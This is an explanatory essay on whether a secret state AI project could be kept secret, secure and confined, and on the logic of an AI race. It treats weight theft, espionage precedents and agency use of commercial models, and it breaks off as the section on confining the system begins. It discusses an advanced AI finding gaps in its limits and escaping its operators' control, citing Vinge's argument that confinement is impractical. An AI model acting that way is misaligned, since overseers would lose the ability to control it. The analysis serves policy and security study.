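# Could a secret government AI be contained, and would one government's restraint stop others?

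## The argument, and how security agencies use AI today

An agency project is an advanced AI system that a state security, intelligence or military body develops or adapts in secret. Since the 1990s, writers on AI have debated whether a government could keep such a system under control, and whether one government's decision not to build one would change what other governments did. A common view is that the system would spread or escape, and that holding back would only leave the technology to rivals.

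The dispute was theoretical for a long time, but by 2026 it concerned working institutions. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified networks, was using a commercial model that its maker had thought too dangerous to release to the public, and an official commission had asked Congress to fund a government AI programme.

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, so a frontier system one year may be ordinary the next. The part of a model most worth stealing is its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and determine how it behaves, because anyone who copies them has the model.

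### Two conclusions and their premises

The conclusion of the first half of the argument is that an agency project cannot be reliably contained. Containment has three parts: secrecy (keeping rivals from learning that the project exists or how it works), security (preventing theft of the weights and methods) and confinement (keeping the system from acting outside the limits its operators set). The premises are as follows.

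1. Advanced AI promises its owner a large military and economic advantage, so rival states have strong reasons to look for an agency project and to copy it.
2. A project big enough to produce frontier AI needs chips, electricity, buildings, suppliers and specialists. Foreign intelligence services can notice these, so secrecy fails in time.
3. The weights are a computer file, and researchers carry the methods in their heads. One successful intrusion or one disloyal employee can give a rival the result.
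4. A system capable enough to justify a secret programme is also capable enough to find gaps in the limits around it.
5. Containment holds only while secrecy, security and confinement all hold.

The conclusion follows if containment fails in any one part, so it is easy to reach but rather coarse. The possible failures differ enormously in how bad they are. A rival that learns the project exists will be frightened, a rival that steals the weights will have the system too, and a system that gets beyond its operators may be under no one's effective control. Evidence that one of these will happen is weak evidence for the others. The conclusion also depends heavily on what "reliably" means. A project that stays hidden for four years and then leaks has failed by a strict standard, but four years may be all its sponsors wanted.

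The second half of the argument is that unilateral restraint, in which one government holds back regardless of what others do, does not stop the others.

6. Several states, or companies within them, can build advanced AI or could learn to within a few years.
7. Each expects to gain by being first and so has reason to hurry, which makes the contest a race.
8. When one government drops out, the others have one competitor fewer and the prize is still there, so they carry on.
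9. Developers in a race cut safety investment: the time, money, computing power and staff that go into making a system safe instead of more capable.

A government that holds back might hope to keep anyone from building the system, to delay others who would build it, or to reduce the risk of accident or misuse by whoever does. The conclusion can be correct about prevention but still be wrong about delay.

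Suppose, for illustration, that a third of a rival's pace comes from copying the leader, partly through theft and partly through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its ability. At that pace, the rival would reach some dangerous level of capability in twelve months. If the leader halts and the rival soon runs out of things to copy, getting there takes eighteen months. The halt delays the rival by six months but doesn't stop it. That delay might or might not make anyone safer. The extra time could go into safety research, and a rival that no longer fears losing might slow down. But if the government that stopped was also the most careful one, someone less careful will now be the first to reach that level.

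The same example shows a tension between the two halves of the argument. If an agency project leaks badly, rivals get a system they would otherwise have had to develop themselves, so not building it would slow them down. The worse the prospects for secrecy and security, the more a single government can delay rivals by abstaining. Someone who fully accepts both conclusions has to explain why rivals could steal so much yet depend so little on what they steal. There may be an explanation (for example, rivals could be close behind and stealing only to save money), but it is an additional premise that needs its own support.

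Neither half settles whether conditional restraint could work, where a government holds back only as long as it can see rivals doing the same. Such a government needs verification, a way to check that other states are keeping an agreement.

### Where the argument comes from

Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, already contains both halves of the argument. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected machines of greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He thought no ban would prevent them, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first." He held that progress would continue even if all the world's governments feared the result, which is a stronger claim than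 the argument needs, since its second conclusion is only about one government acting alone. He based his claim on the advantages of automation and cited no bans that governments had tried.

Vinge was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler, who believed that people could confine a superhuman machine and safely examine its results. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. He also considered building rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than those without them, and that human competition would then defeat the safeguard by favouring the more dangerous machines.

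The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these ideas at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He considered how a project with a large enough lead over the next developer, measured in months or in units of capability, could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He also discussed why a government might take over a private project that came close, and how developers who fear that a rival will overtake them might take fewer precautions.

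In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that there would be "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. He expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

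Aschenbrenner accepts that rivals will try to steal the weights, but he sees poor security as a reason for the state project. He argues that companies cannot withstand a determined foreign intelligence service and that only a government can supply the necessary vetting, monitoring and guarded data centres. This is compatible with the first conclusion, because a state might guard the weights better than a start-up and still not well enough to prevent theft. He also did not want the whole project kept secret. He noted that Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb, and suggested that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials.

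The idea had official backing within months. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first among its ten key recommendations. The commission advises Congress on relations with China, and all twelve members voted for the report. They asked for multiyear contracting authority to fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating, which would give the project national priority for supplies. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios (2025) that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies". He also said that the United States should assume China might surprise it at any time and should not count on US intelligence services for a warning, so his case for speed rested partly on not knowing how far along China was.

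Some people close to government objected to the comparison with the bomb. Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, preferred the Apollo moon programme as a model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argued that knowledge of the technology had already spread too far for anyone to contain it, and that a secret military effort could start the race with China that its supporters feared losing. They still wanted a large public programme, and objected more to secrecy and military control than to speed.

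### What the agencies have

American agencies mostly buy their AI. In May 2026 DefenseScoop (2026) reported that eight companies had agreed to deploy frontier AI on the Defense Department's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The deals cover Impact Level 6 networks, which handle secret data (Breaking Defense, 2026), and the semi-official Impact Level 7. A month later President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It directs agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology and to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

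General Joshua Rudd heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber-operations arm. He announced a joint task force to work out how the two organisations could safely run Silicon Valley's models on their most highly classified networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, relaying a Politico story, reports that the immediate trigger was new models that can find security flaws faster than the best human hackers. Cyber Command had its first dedicated AI budget in 2026. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), the command is spending it on trials of commercial products and on infrastructure that lets operators switch between vendors' models, including an open-source Chinese model if they want one.

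The NSA's best-documented tool is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to lift its limits on certain military uses. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using the model anyway, and the agency has since tried it on military networks, among other things. CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* reports that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers went to the agency to help. That detail comes from one anonymous source who spoke to the Financial Times, and it is unclear whether the engineers take part in operations or only teach.

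Michael Ellis, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told The Washington Times (2025), "We have in-house capabilities, we are bringing models onto the high side." He said the agency was looking broadly at different routes to AGI through its science directorate, its laboratories and In-Q-Tel's investments, but declined to give specifics.

Hardware limits the intelligence agencies' use of AI. They lacked enough of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which cited the New York Times. Anthropic's Mythos could run on older chips, and the White House chief of staff personally approved the NSA's continued use of the company's models. The New York Times also reported that the administration had approved a request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips, chiefly for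 the CIA and the NSA, and build data centres to house them.

### Running a model and training one

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a service that a company controls, run a version inside a government environment, or receive a model for security testing, all of which differ from making a model.

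Training produces the weights. A developer passes enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. At each step, a program adjusts the weights slightly so that the model predicts the data a little better. Further training on graded tasks then shapes how the model behaves. Running the finished model takes far less computing power. An operator loads the weights onto a smaller set of chips and sends in requests. Fine-tuning, which means training finished weights a bit more on special material, takes an amount of computing power between the two. An agency might fine-tune a model on intercepted messages in a rare language.

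These arrangements have quite different consequences for containment. When the company hosts the model, it holds the weights, and their safety depends mostly on its defences. When an agency runs a copy on its own machines, a spy has one more place to reach the weights, though probably a better-guarded one. In both cases rivals already know that the model exists, and often what it can do, because the company has publicised it. Secrecy can therefore cover only how the agency uses the model and what it has changed. A secretly fine-tuned commercial model fully counts as an agency project, and it would be surprising if the agencies had none. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, spoke to Axios about what the command would already know "if we train a model to go hack an entire country". He was speaking hypothetically, and "train" could mean only fine-tuning.

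Nothing in this public reporting shows a security agency training its own frontier model. Ellis's "in-house capabilities" could refer to anything from a search tool to an advanced model. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such model exists, because a secret project is meant to stay out of the news. The agencies' efforts to buy models are better evidence. An agency that secretly had a model as capable as Mythos would have little need to seek White House approval for a supplier the Pentagon had blacklisted, and would be unlikely to run short of chips for models it could buy. The public record is also almost entirely American, so it does not show what Chinese or Russian services are doing.

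The first reason an agency would find it hard to train a frontier model alone is computing power. Chessen and Martell wrote that the cost of training a model might reach $100 billion by 2027. The reported chip request is less than a tenth of that, and the agencies need those chips to run models. A rich state could afford $100 billion, but the sum is too large to hide in an intelligence budget. Chessen and Martell estimated that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took about 0.4 per cent of American output a year, or $100 billion at today's scale.

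An agency would find it harder to get staff than money. The people who know how to train these systems work at a handful of companies, and the agency would have to recruit them, vet them and persuade them to stop publishing. If the report about Anthropic's engineers is right, the NSA wanted outside help even to use a finished model.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that a national project built from the existing supply chain could bring Chinese sabotage devices into its data centres, and that most AI chips are fabricated and packaged in Taiwan. Moving that work to the United States would take years.

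Dependence on companies has already interrupted the agencies' work. In June 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and some NSA analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions that had affected access. This kind of interruption gives an agency a motive to own its model. But each of these obstacles pushes an agency that tries towards more construction, hiring and contracts, and so towards a project that outsiders can see. A state could very likely train a frontier model if it wanted to, but the premise about secrecy concerns training one without anyone noticing, which is much harder.

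### Three forms of state project

A government could nationalise a developer, contract with one, or steer private companies without owning them.

Nationalisation would put the model weights, staff and computers under state control, but it would be slow and conspicuous. Some leading laboratories are parts of far larger companies, and a forced takeover would bring lawsuits and probably resignations. It would also end the competition that American officials credit for their country's lead.

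*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, describes how the idea nonetheless entered ordinary politics in June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares, which would go into a public fund with voting rights and seats on company boards. Three days later Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already been privately pitching a government stake to officials. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporate and government power, while Alex Karp, who runs the defence-software company Palantir, said he had been warning other executives for six months that it was coming. Most of this debate was about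 jobs, profits and public anger. A shareholding would give the government dividends and perhaps votes. Neither Sanders nor Trump was proposing to classify a company's work or take charge of its machines, which officials would also have to do to turn it into an agency project.

The commission had contracting in mind, and Aschenbrenner also thought it more likely than literal nationalisation. He compared the arrangement to the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and imagined a joint venture between laboratories, cloud providers and the government. The state would supply money and guards, and company staff would do the work. Contracting makes the project feasible, but it also means more people to watch, because a contractor that also sells to the public has customers, investors and former employees who all know something about its methods.

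The third form, soft nationalisation, is a gradual build-up of government control through rules, purchases and pressure, while the companies stay private. The United States had moved some way towards this by late 2026. Under an executive order of June 2, the NSA decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of early access. The order rules out compulsory licensing, but Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) that companies can opt out of the programme but not the designation. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read the order and the June memorandum together as a turn to a more "custodial" stance. The export controls and the supply-chain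 label were cruder measures. They also showed the limits of pressure, because according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the government could not shut Anthropic out for long once Mythos had appeared.

Soft control leaves the weights with companies, so an agency that relies on it depends on those companies' security. Soft control is also vulnerable to the competitive pressure described in the second half of the argument. An earlier draft of the June order provided for 90 days of early access. Trump rejected that draft hours before the planned signing. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The version he signed allows 30 days, and Sacks welcomed the change because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

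## Keeping the project and its results from rival states

A rival state can profit from an agency project in four ways. It can notice that the project exists, recruit someone who works there, steal the weights, or reach the same result with its own researchers. Vetting, guards and locked buildings hinder spies and thieves, but they can't stop a rival whose scientists are able to reach the same result on their own.

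### Noticing the project

A rival may not need spies to notice a secret project. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist then serving in the air force, went to a library and looked through foreign journals for reactions to his work on nuclear fission. He found that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, concluded that their governments were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. His was not the only warning, since Soviet intelligence already had documents on the British effort from a source in London.

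If researchers stopped publishing, it would reveal less today, because AI companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons. Missing researchers would still be a clue, because few people have led the training of a frontier model and rivals follow their careers. If thirty of them left their jobs in the same spring and stopped attending conferences, a foreign intelligence service would probably guess why.

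A large project also leaves physical traces. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes a secure new data centre that would draw around a gigawatt, roughly the average demand of 800,000 American homes. Such a site needs a grid connection or its own power station, large transformers, cooling equipment and several hundred thousand AI chips, which only a few firms sell. An analyst could use the construction and purchases to estimate how much computing power the project will have and when it will start work. These traces would not show how the staff train the system or how well it works.

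A government could avoid most of the outward signs of a secret project by hiding it inside ordinary data centres. Suppose a cloud company has ten similar buildings and sets aside a tenth of the chips in each for a classified customer. Nobody has to build anything new, the chips are a small part of a commercial order, and the power company keeps supplying a longstanding customer. From outside, a secret training run looks like a public one, so many of the satellite and chip-record checks that a treaty might rely on would also fail. The remaining weak point is the cloud company's staff, some of whom know that they have a customer they can't discuss.

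Hiding a project this way makes it harder to guard. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the best-protected alternative, a purpose-built site modelled on the rooms where American officials handle highly classified material. It would have thick concrete walls, armed guards, no phones, no link to outside networks, and hardware that investigators have checked for tampering. Such a site is about the most conspicuous way to house computers. A commercial building attracts no attention, but it exposes the project to the company's contractors, repair staff and management software. Rivals are therefore most likely to notice a big project when the government running it has put security first.

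How much a rival gains by noticing a secret project depends on what it already knew. When Soviet physicists heard of the atomic project, they learned that serious people thought a bomb was feasible. Frontier AI is already on public sale, so a foreign government that heard an agency had a special model would learn little about what is possible. It would mainly learn about the other side's intentions, and might spend more on its own programme as a result. There may be nothing for a rival to notice if the project is only a commercial model that an agency has fine-tuned on machines it already owns.

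### Recruiting someone inside

A rival state can recruit an insider if it finds one willing person with access. That person can provide information that satellites cannot photograph, including designs, methods and an account of which ideas failed.

The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked their backgrounds, according to AI Frontiers. At Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, scientists lived on site and had to report contacts with people outside their usual circles. At least four people there passed secrets to the Soviet Union anyway.

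Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and a communist, arrived with the British team and joined the laboratory's theoretical division in August 1944. He had been reporting to Soviet intelligence since 1941. In June 1945, about six weeks before the first test, he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, who had joined the laboratory at eighteen, approached the Soviets while on leave in the autumn of 1944. He thought an American monopoly would be dangerous, and he told them about implosion, which sets off the plutonium by squeezing it with explosives. Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other, so Moscow could check one account against the other.

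Wartime security officers caught neither Fuchs nor Hall. American codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949 from old Soviet telegrams, and a British court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison. The telegrams also implicated Hall, but the FBI could not use them in court without revealing that it could read them, and he was never charged. The public learned of his role in the 1990s.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. That was four years after the first American test, and only weeks after the CIA had given mid-1953 as the most probable date. A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that spies had saved the Soviet programme at least eighteen months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. They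 had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951. Even with documents from Los Alamos, the Soviets still had to find and process enough uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium, which caused much of the delay in the 1940s.

On these estimates, perfect security would have lengthened the American monopoly from four years to perhaps six. A leak from an AI project could help a rival more or less than that, depending on what the insider takes. A training method is like Fuchs's description, because the rival still needs the industrial capacity to use it, which for AI means many chips and the power to run them. The weights are more like a finished bomb, because the rival needs only enough chips to run them.

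The more people have access to the project, the more likely it is that one of them will pass its secrets to a rival. Suppose each person has a one in a thousand chance of doing so each year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody in a group of 1,000 does so over four years is 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2 per cent. For a group of 100, it is 67 per cent. The rate is made up, and a real intelligence service chooses its targets instead of waiting for volunteers, but the case for small groups doesn't depend on the exact figure.

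Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that even the strictest protection would not require a whole organisation to work in a sealed building, because most laboratory staff don't need to read the full weights of the best model. Isolating everyone could hurt recruitment. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told the same publication that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would leave for a start-up.

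Vetting is slow and has a mixed record. A standard American background check can take months or years. By one measure, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China. *America's Superintelligence Project* treats this as a serious danger and adds that Chinese intelligence also approaches US citizens with family or financial ties to the mainland. But nationality would have been a poor guide to who was a risk in the famous cases. Hall was American, and Fuchs was a British subject whom an ally had vouched for. Edward Snowden, who took a huge collection of NSA documents to give to journalists in 2013, was an American contractor with a clearance.

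After the Snowden leaks, the NSA began monitoring its staff for unusual behaviour and requiring two authorised people to approve certain sensitive tasks. Such controls are quite good at limiting what one person can copy, but they can't do much about what a researcher remembers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 routes by which methods could leak, some of which need only a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Methods are harder to protect than weights because they are scattered across code, documents and people's heads. RAND nevertheless considers the problem tractable, and thinks most frontier developers may already be taking many of the basic precautions.

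### Stealing the weights

A rival that steals the weights gets a working model without paying to train it. It can run the model, fine-tune it for its own purposes and remove any limits the developer trained into it. To steal the weights, it must reach a machine that holds them and get a very large file out.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published RAND's study of the problem in 2024, and people in the field still use its scale. They identified 38 distinct routes of attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive was a co-author. The study set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

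- Level 1: amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more capable groups.
- Level 2: professional hackers who take opportunities as they come.
- Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: the ordinary operations of the leading state hacking services.
- Level 5: the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

AI Frontiers describes the attacker at the top of this scale as an organisation of a thousand people or more, with years to work on the attack. Such an attacker can try to hack the network, recruit staff and tamper with equipment before delivery, all at once.

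Companies have made only limited progress up the scale since then. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, put frontier AI companies at roughly Level 3. This is a commentator's estimate, not an audit, but nothing public suggests that any company has reached Level 5. The same commentator described a breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Gaining access to a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the group got in through a contractor's access, and the NSA was using the same model family.

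Plans for the top security level are at an early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including some from AI laboratories, chip suppliers and government, that is drafting a roadmap and a standard. The group wants to help protect frontier laboratories against state attacks by 2028, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, the Foresight Institute's profile of the group's director. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national programme to reach that level.

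One inexpensive defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A two-terabyte file takes about 44 hours to send at 100 megabits a second. If the operator limits all outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, the same file takes 185 days, while the model can still send out far more text than a small group of analysts could read. The limit does not stop someone from carrying out a copy on a drive, so the site also needs guards, searches and locked hardware.

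A developer has to settle the expensive parts of security before the site opens. *America's Superintelligence Project* argues that nobody can add adequate security later, because data centres take years to build and engineers can't redesign chips quickly. Each precaution also slows research. One former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises that the company's leaders probably understood the danger of espionage and had calculated that better security would make them fall behind. He was guessing, but any developer in a race has an incentive to put speed ahead of security.

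The Harrises interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. Insiders told them that states were regularly stealing model weights, and one researcher said his colleagues joked that theirs was the leading Chinese AI lab. The Harrises feared that China would wait until an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, take what it needed, sabotage the laboratory's work and let Chinese companies finish the job.

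Most of these witnesses are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the accusation about weights. The Harrises cite public reports for less dramatic cases, such as phishing emails to OpenAI employees and a former Google engineer who took trade secrets to Chinese firms. Neither case shows that a state obtained a frontier model's weights. The lack of a public case is little reassurance, because a thief would have good reason to hide such a success. Still, "almost certainly" is not a measured probability.

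An agency has some advantages over a company here. It can keep its model off the internet, and Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to prevent someone from extracting the weights of an AI system that is connected to it. If the agency never offers the model to the public, outside customers can't distill it. Security agencies also have decades of practice at guarding secrets.

Governments have also lost some very valuable secrets. In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools that experts traced to the NSA. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the agency, but many organisations had not installed it. In May someone used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that spread by itself between computers, locked people's files and demanded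 a ransom. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese group had used versions of some of these tools in March 2016, months before the first leak. Symantec suggested that the group might have captured them when the NSA used them in an attack. A rival would not be able to capture a model this way if it stayed on an agency's own machines, but could capture attack code that the model wrote.

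Model weights are harder to smuggle out than hacking tools because they are much bigger, and they need expensive chips to run. But a software company can fix the flaw that a stolen hacking tool exploits, as Microsoft did. There is no equivalent fix for a stolen model, so its original owner can only wait for it to become outdated.

### Reaching the same result alone

A rival can also do the work itself. It needs able researchers, enough computing power and a reason to look at the problem. A system it builds is usually better than one it steals, because its own people understand how the system works and can improve it.

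The best-known example comes from Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. This is now called public-key cryptography, and it protects most internet traffic. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973, and in 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997.

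Researchers outside GCHQ made the same discoveries without a leak. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in 1976, along with a method like Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, which is essentially Cocks's scheme. GCHQ kept its secret for 27 years, but its lead over outside researchers was about six years for the idea and under four for the working system. It made little use of either in that time.

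American officials were uneasy about the open research. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering association that publishing work on cryptography might break arms export law. The MIT researchers held back copies of their paper for some months before sending them out.

Another discovery from the same decade stayed secret much longer. By 1974 researchers at IBM had found differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers by tracking how small changes in a message affect the encrypted version, and they agreed with the NSA to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Shamir published the technique around 1990, about sixteen years later. Neither interval is a good forecast for AI, because few people outside government worked on ciphers in the 1970s, whereas several rich companies and at least two large states are working on similar AI problems with similar tools.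 The gaps in AI will probably be shorter, except where a rival lacks the computing power.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

In 2026 AI systems began to make discoveries of this kind, and the NSA again had to decide how far to restrain researchers outside the agency. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new "post-quantum" standards, which should protect data from quantum computers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, distinguished those papers from unpublished findings about encryption in use today. The dispute was mainly about the unpublished findings.

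Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google reported unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The companies had been discussing this progress with the government since the summer. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work. In mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*.

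On 2 December the NSA publicly urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The next day the New York Times, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency reportedly wanted a small team, working closely with it, to do any further research. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and found it unclear whether every laboratory had complied. The NSA then disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so its exact request remains uncertain.

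A small team would make sense as protection against spies and thieves, because fewer people would know the results and fewer machines would hold them. It would not affect a foreign laboratory working on the same mathematics.

The companies relied on that second point in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models, and that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the results, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates. But they announced no pause in research, and noted that "American labs are not the only research labs."

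They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported careful disclosure and close cooperation with security agencies. But she distinguished between being careful about publishing discoveries and slowing down research, and argued that nobody can assume mathematical results will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so less research would also mean weaker defences. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies have an interest in avoiding limits on their work, but these interests don't make the argument wrong.

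The separate discoveries support her, but they are only moderate evidence that a laboratory in Beijing is close behind. It is unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, and without dates outsiders cannot tell how far apart the discoveries were. OpenAI and Anthropic are also both in San Francisco, recruit from the same pool of researchers, and know a good deal about each other's methods.

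The public warning may have helped rivals. Once the government linked its call for new encryption to recent AI discoveries, foreign researchers knew that a search was likely to succeed, much as physicists knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Officials could hardly have avoided this, because banks and software companies won't replace their encryption at great expense without a reason. But officials did limit the damage. Johnson noted that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards, and Faisal relayed a Financial Times report that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version of RSA that protects many websites.

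Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them did not help attackers, and other researchers could learn from them.

### Secrets that lasted

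Some large government projects have stayed secret for as long as their governments needed. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, near the end of the Second World War. Germany could have ruined the project by changing its codes, but it never learned during the war that the staff were reading messages from its Enigma machines. The British public did not find out until 1974. Commanders helped by hiding the source. Before attacking a convoy found through a decoded message, for example, they might send a plane to "discover" it. The secret did leak to the Soviet Union, an ally that had no wish to ruin the project, because one of the staff, John Cairncross, was passing decoded German messages to Moscow.

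Stealth aircraft are an even better example for defenders of secrecy. Lockheed first flew a small demonstrator in 1977 and the F-117 attack aircraft in 1981, and the US Air Force did not acknowledge the F-117 until 1988. Russia and China flew their first stealth fighters in 2010 and 2011. The theory was never secret. Lockheed's engineers used equations that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in 1962. The Soviet Union still fell decades behind because it lacked the computing power, the materials and perhaps the interest to build an aircraft from them. A rival that knows how frontier AI works but can't get enough chips might be in a similar position.

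These cases count against the claim that secrecy must fail. The United States had a four-year monopoly on the bomb despite spies inside Los Alamos, and four years would be an enormous lead in AI. An agency that wants to use a model's discoveries before others can make them may be content with a few months' lead.

A few months of secrecy would help, for example, with the unpublished cryptographic weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, with the critical ones done sooner. If the details stay secret until then, those systems will be safe from this danger, even if a foreign laboratory finds the weaknesses a year later. Many other organisations will take longer. The new encryption also can't protect messages that an intelligence service has already intercepted and stored, so those may still be exposed if the weaknesses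 become known after every system has changed over.

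## Keeping the system itself confined

An agency could keep its project secret and prevent every theft, and still lose control of the system it had built. To keep the system confined, the agency has to limit what the system can reach, what it can tell people, and what people do with its advice.

The most familiar limits are on the system's reach: which networks, files and machines the agency lets it use, and whether it can send messages or run code. The agency can also limit communication by deciding who receives the output and in what form, because a reader can do things that the system can't. The people who receive the advice need rules too, for example that no commander may order a strike based only on the system's output.

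### A system that only writes assessments

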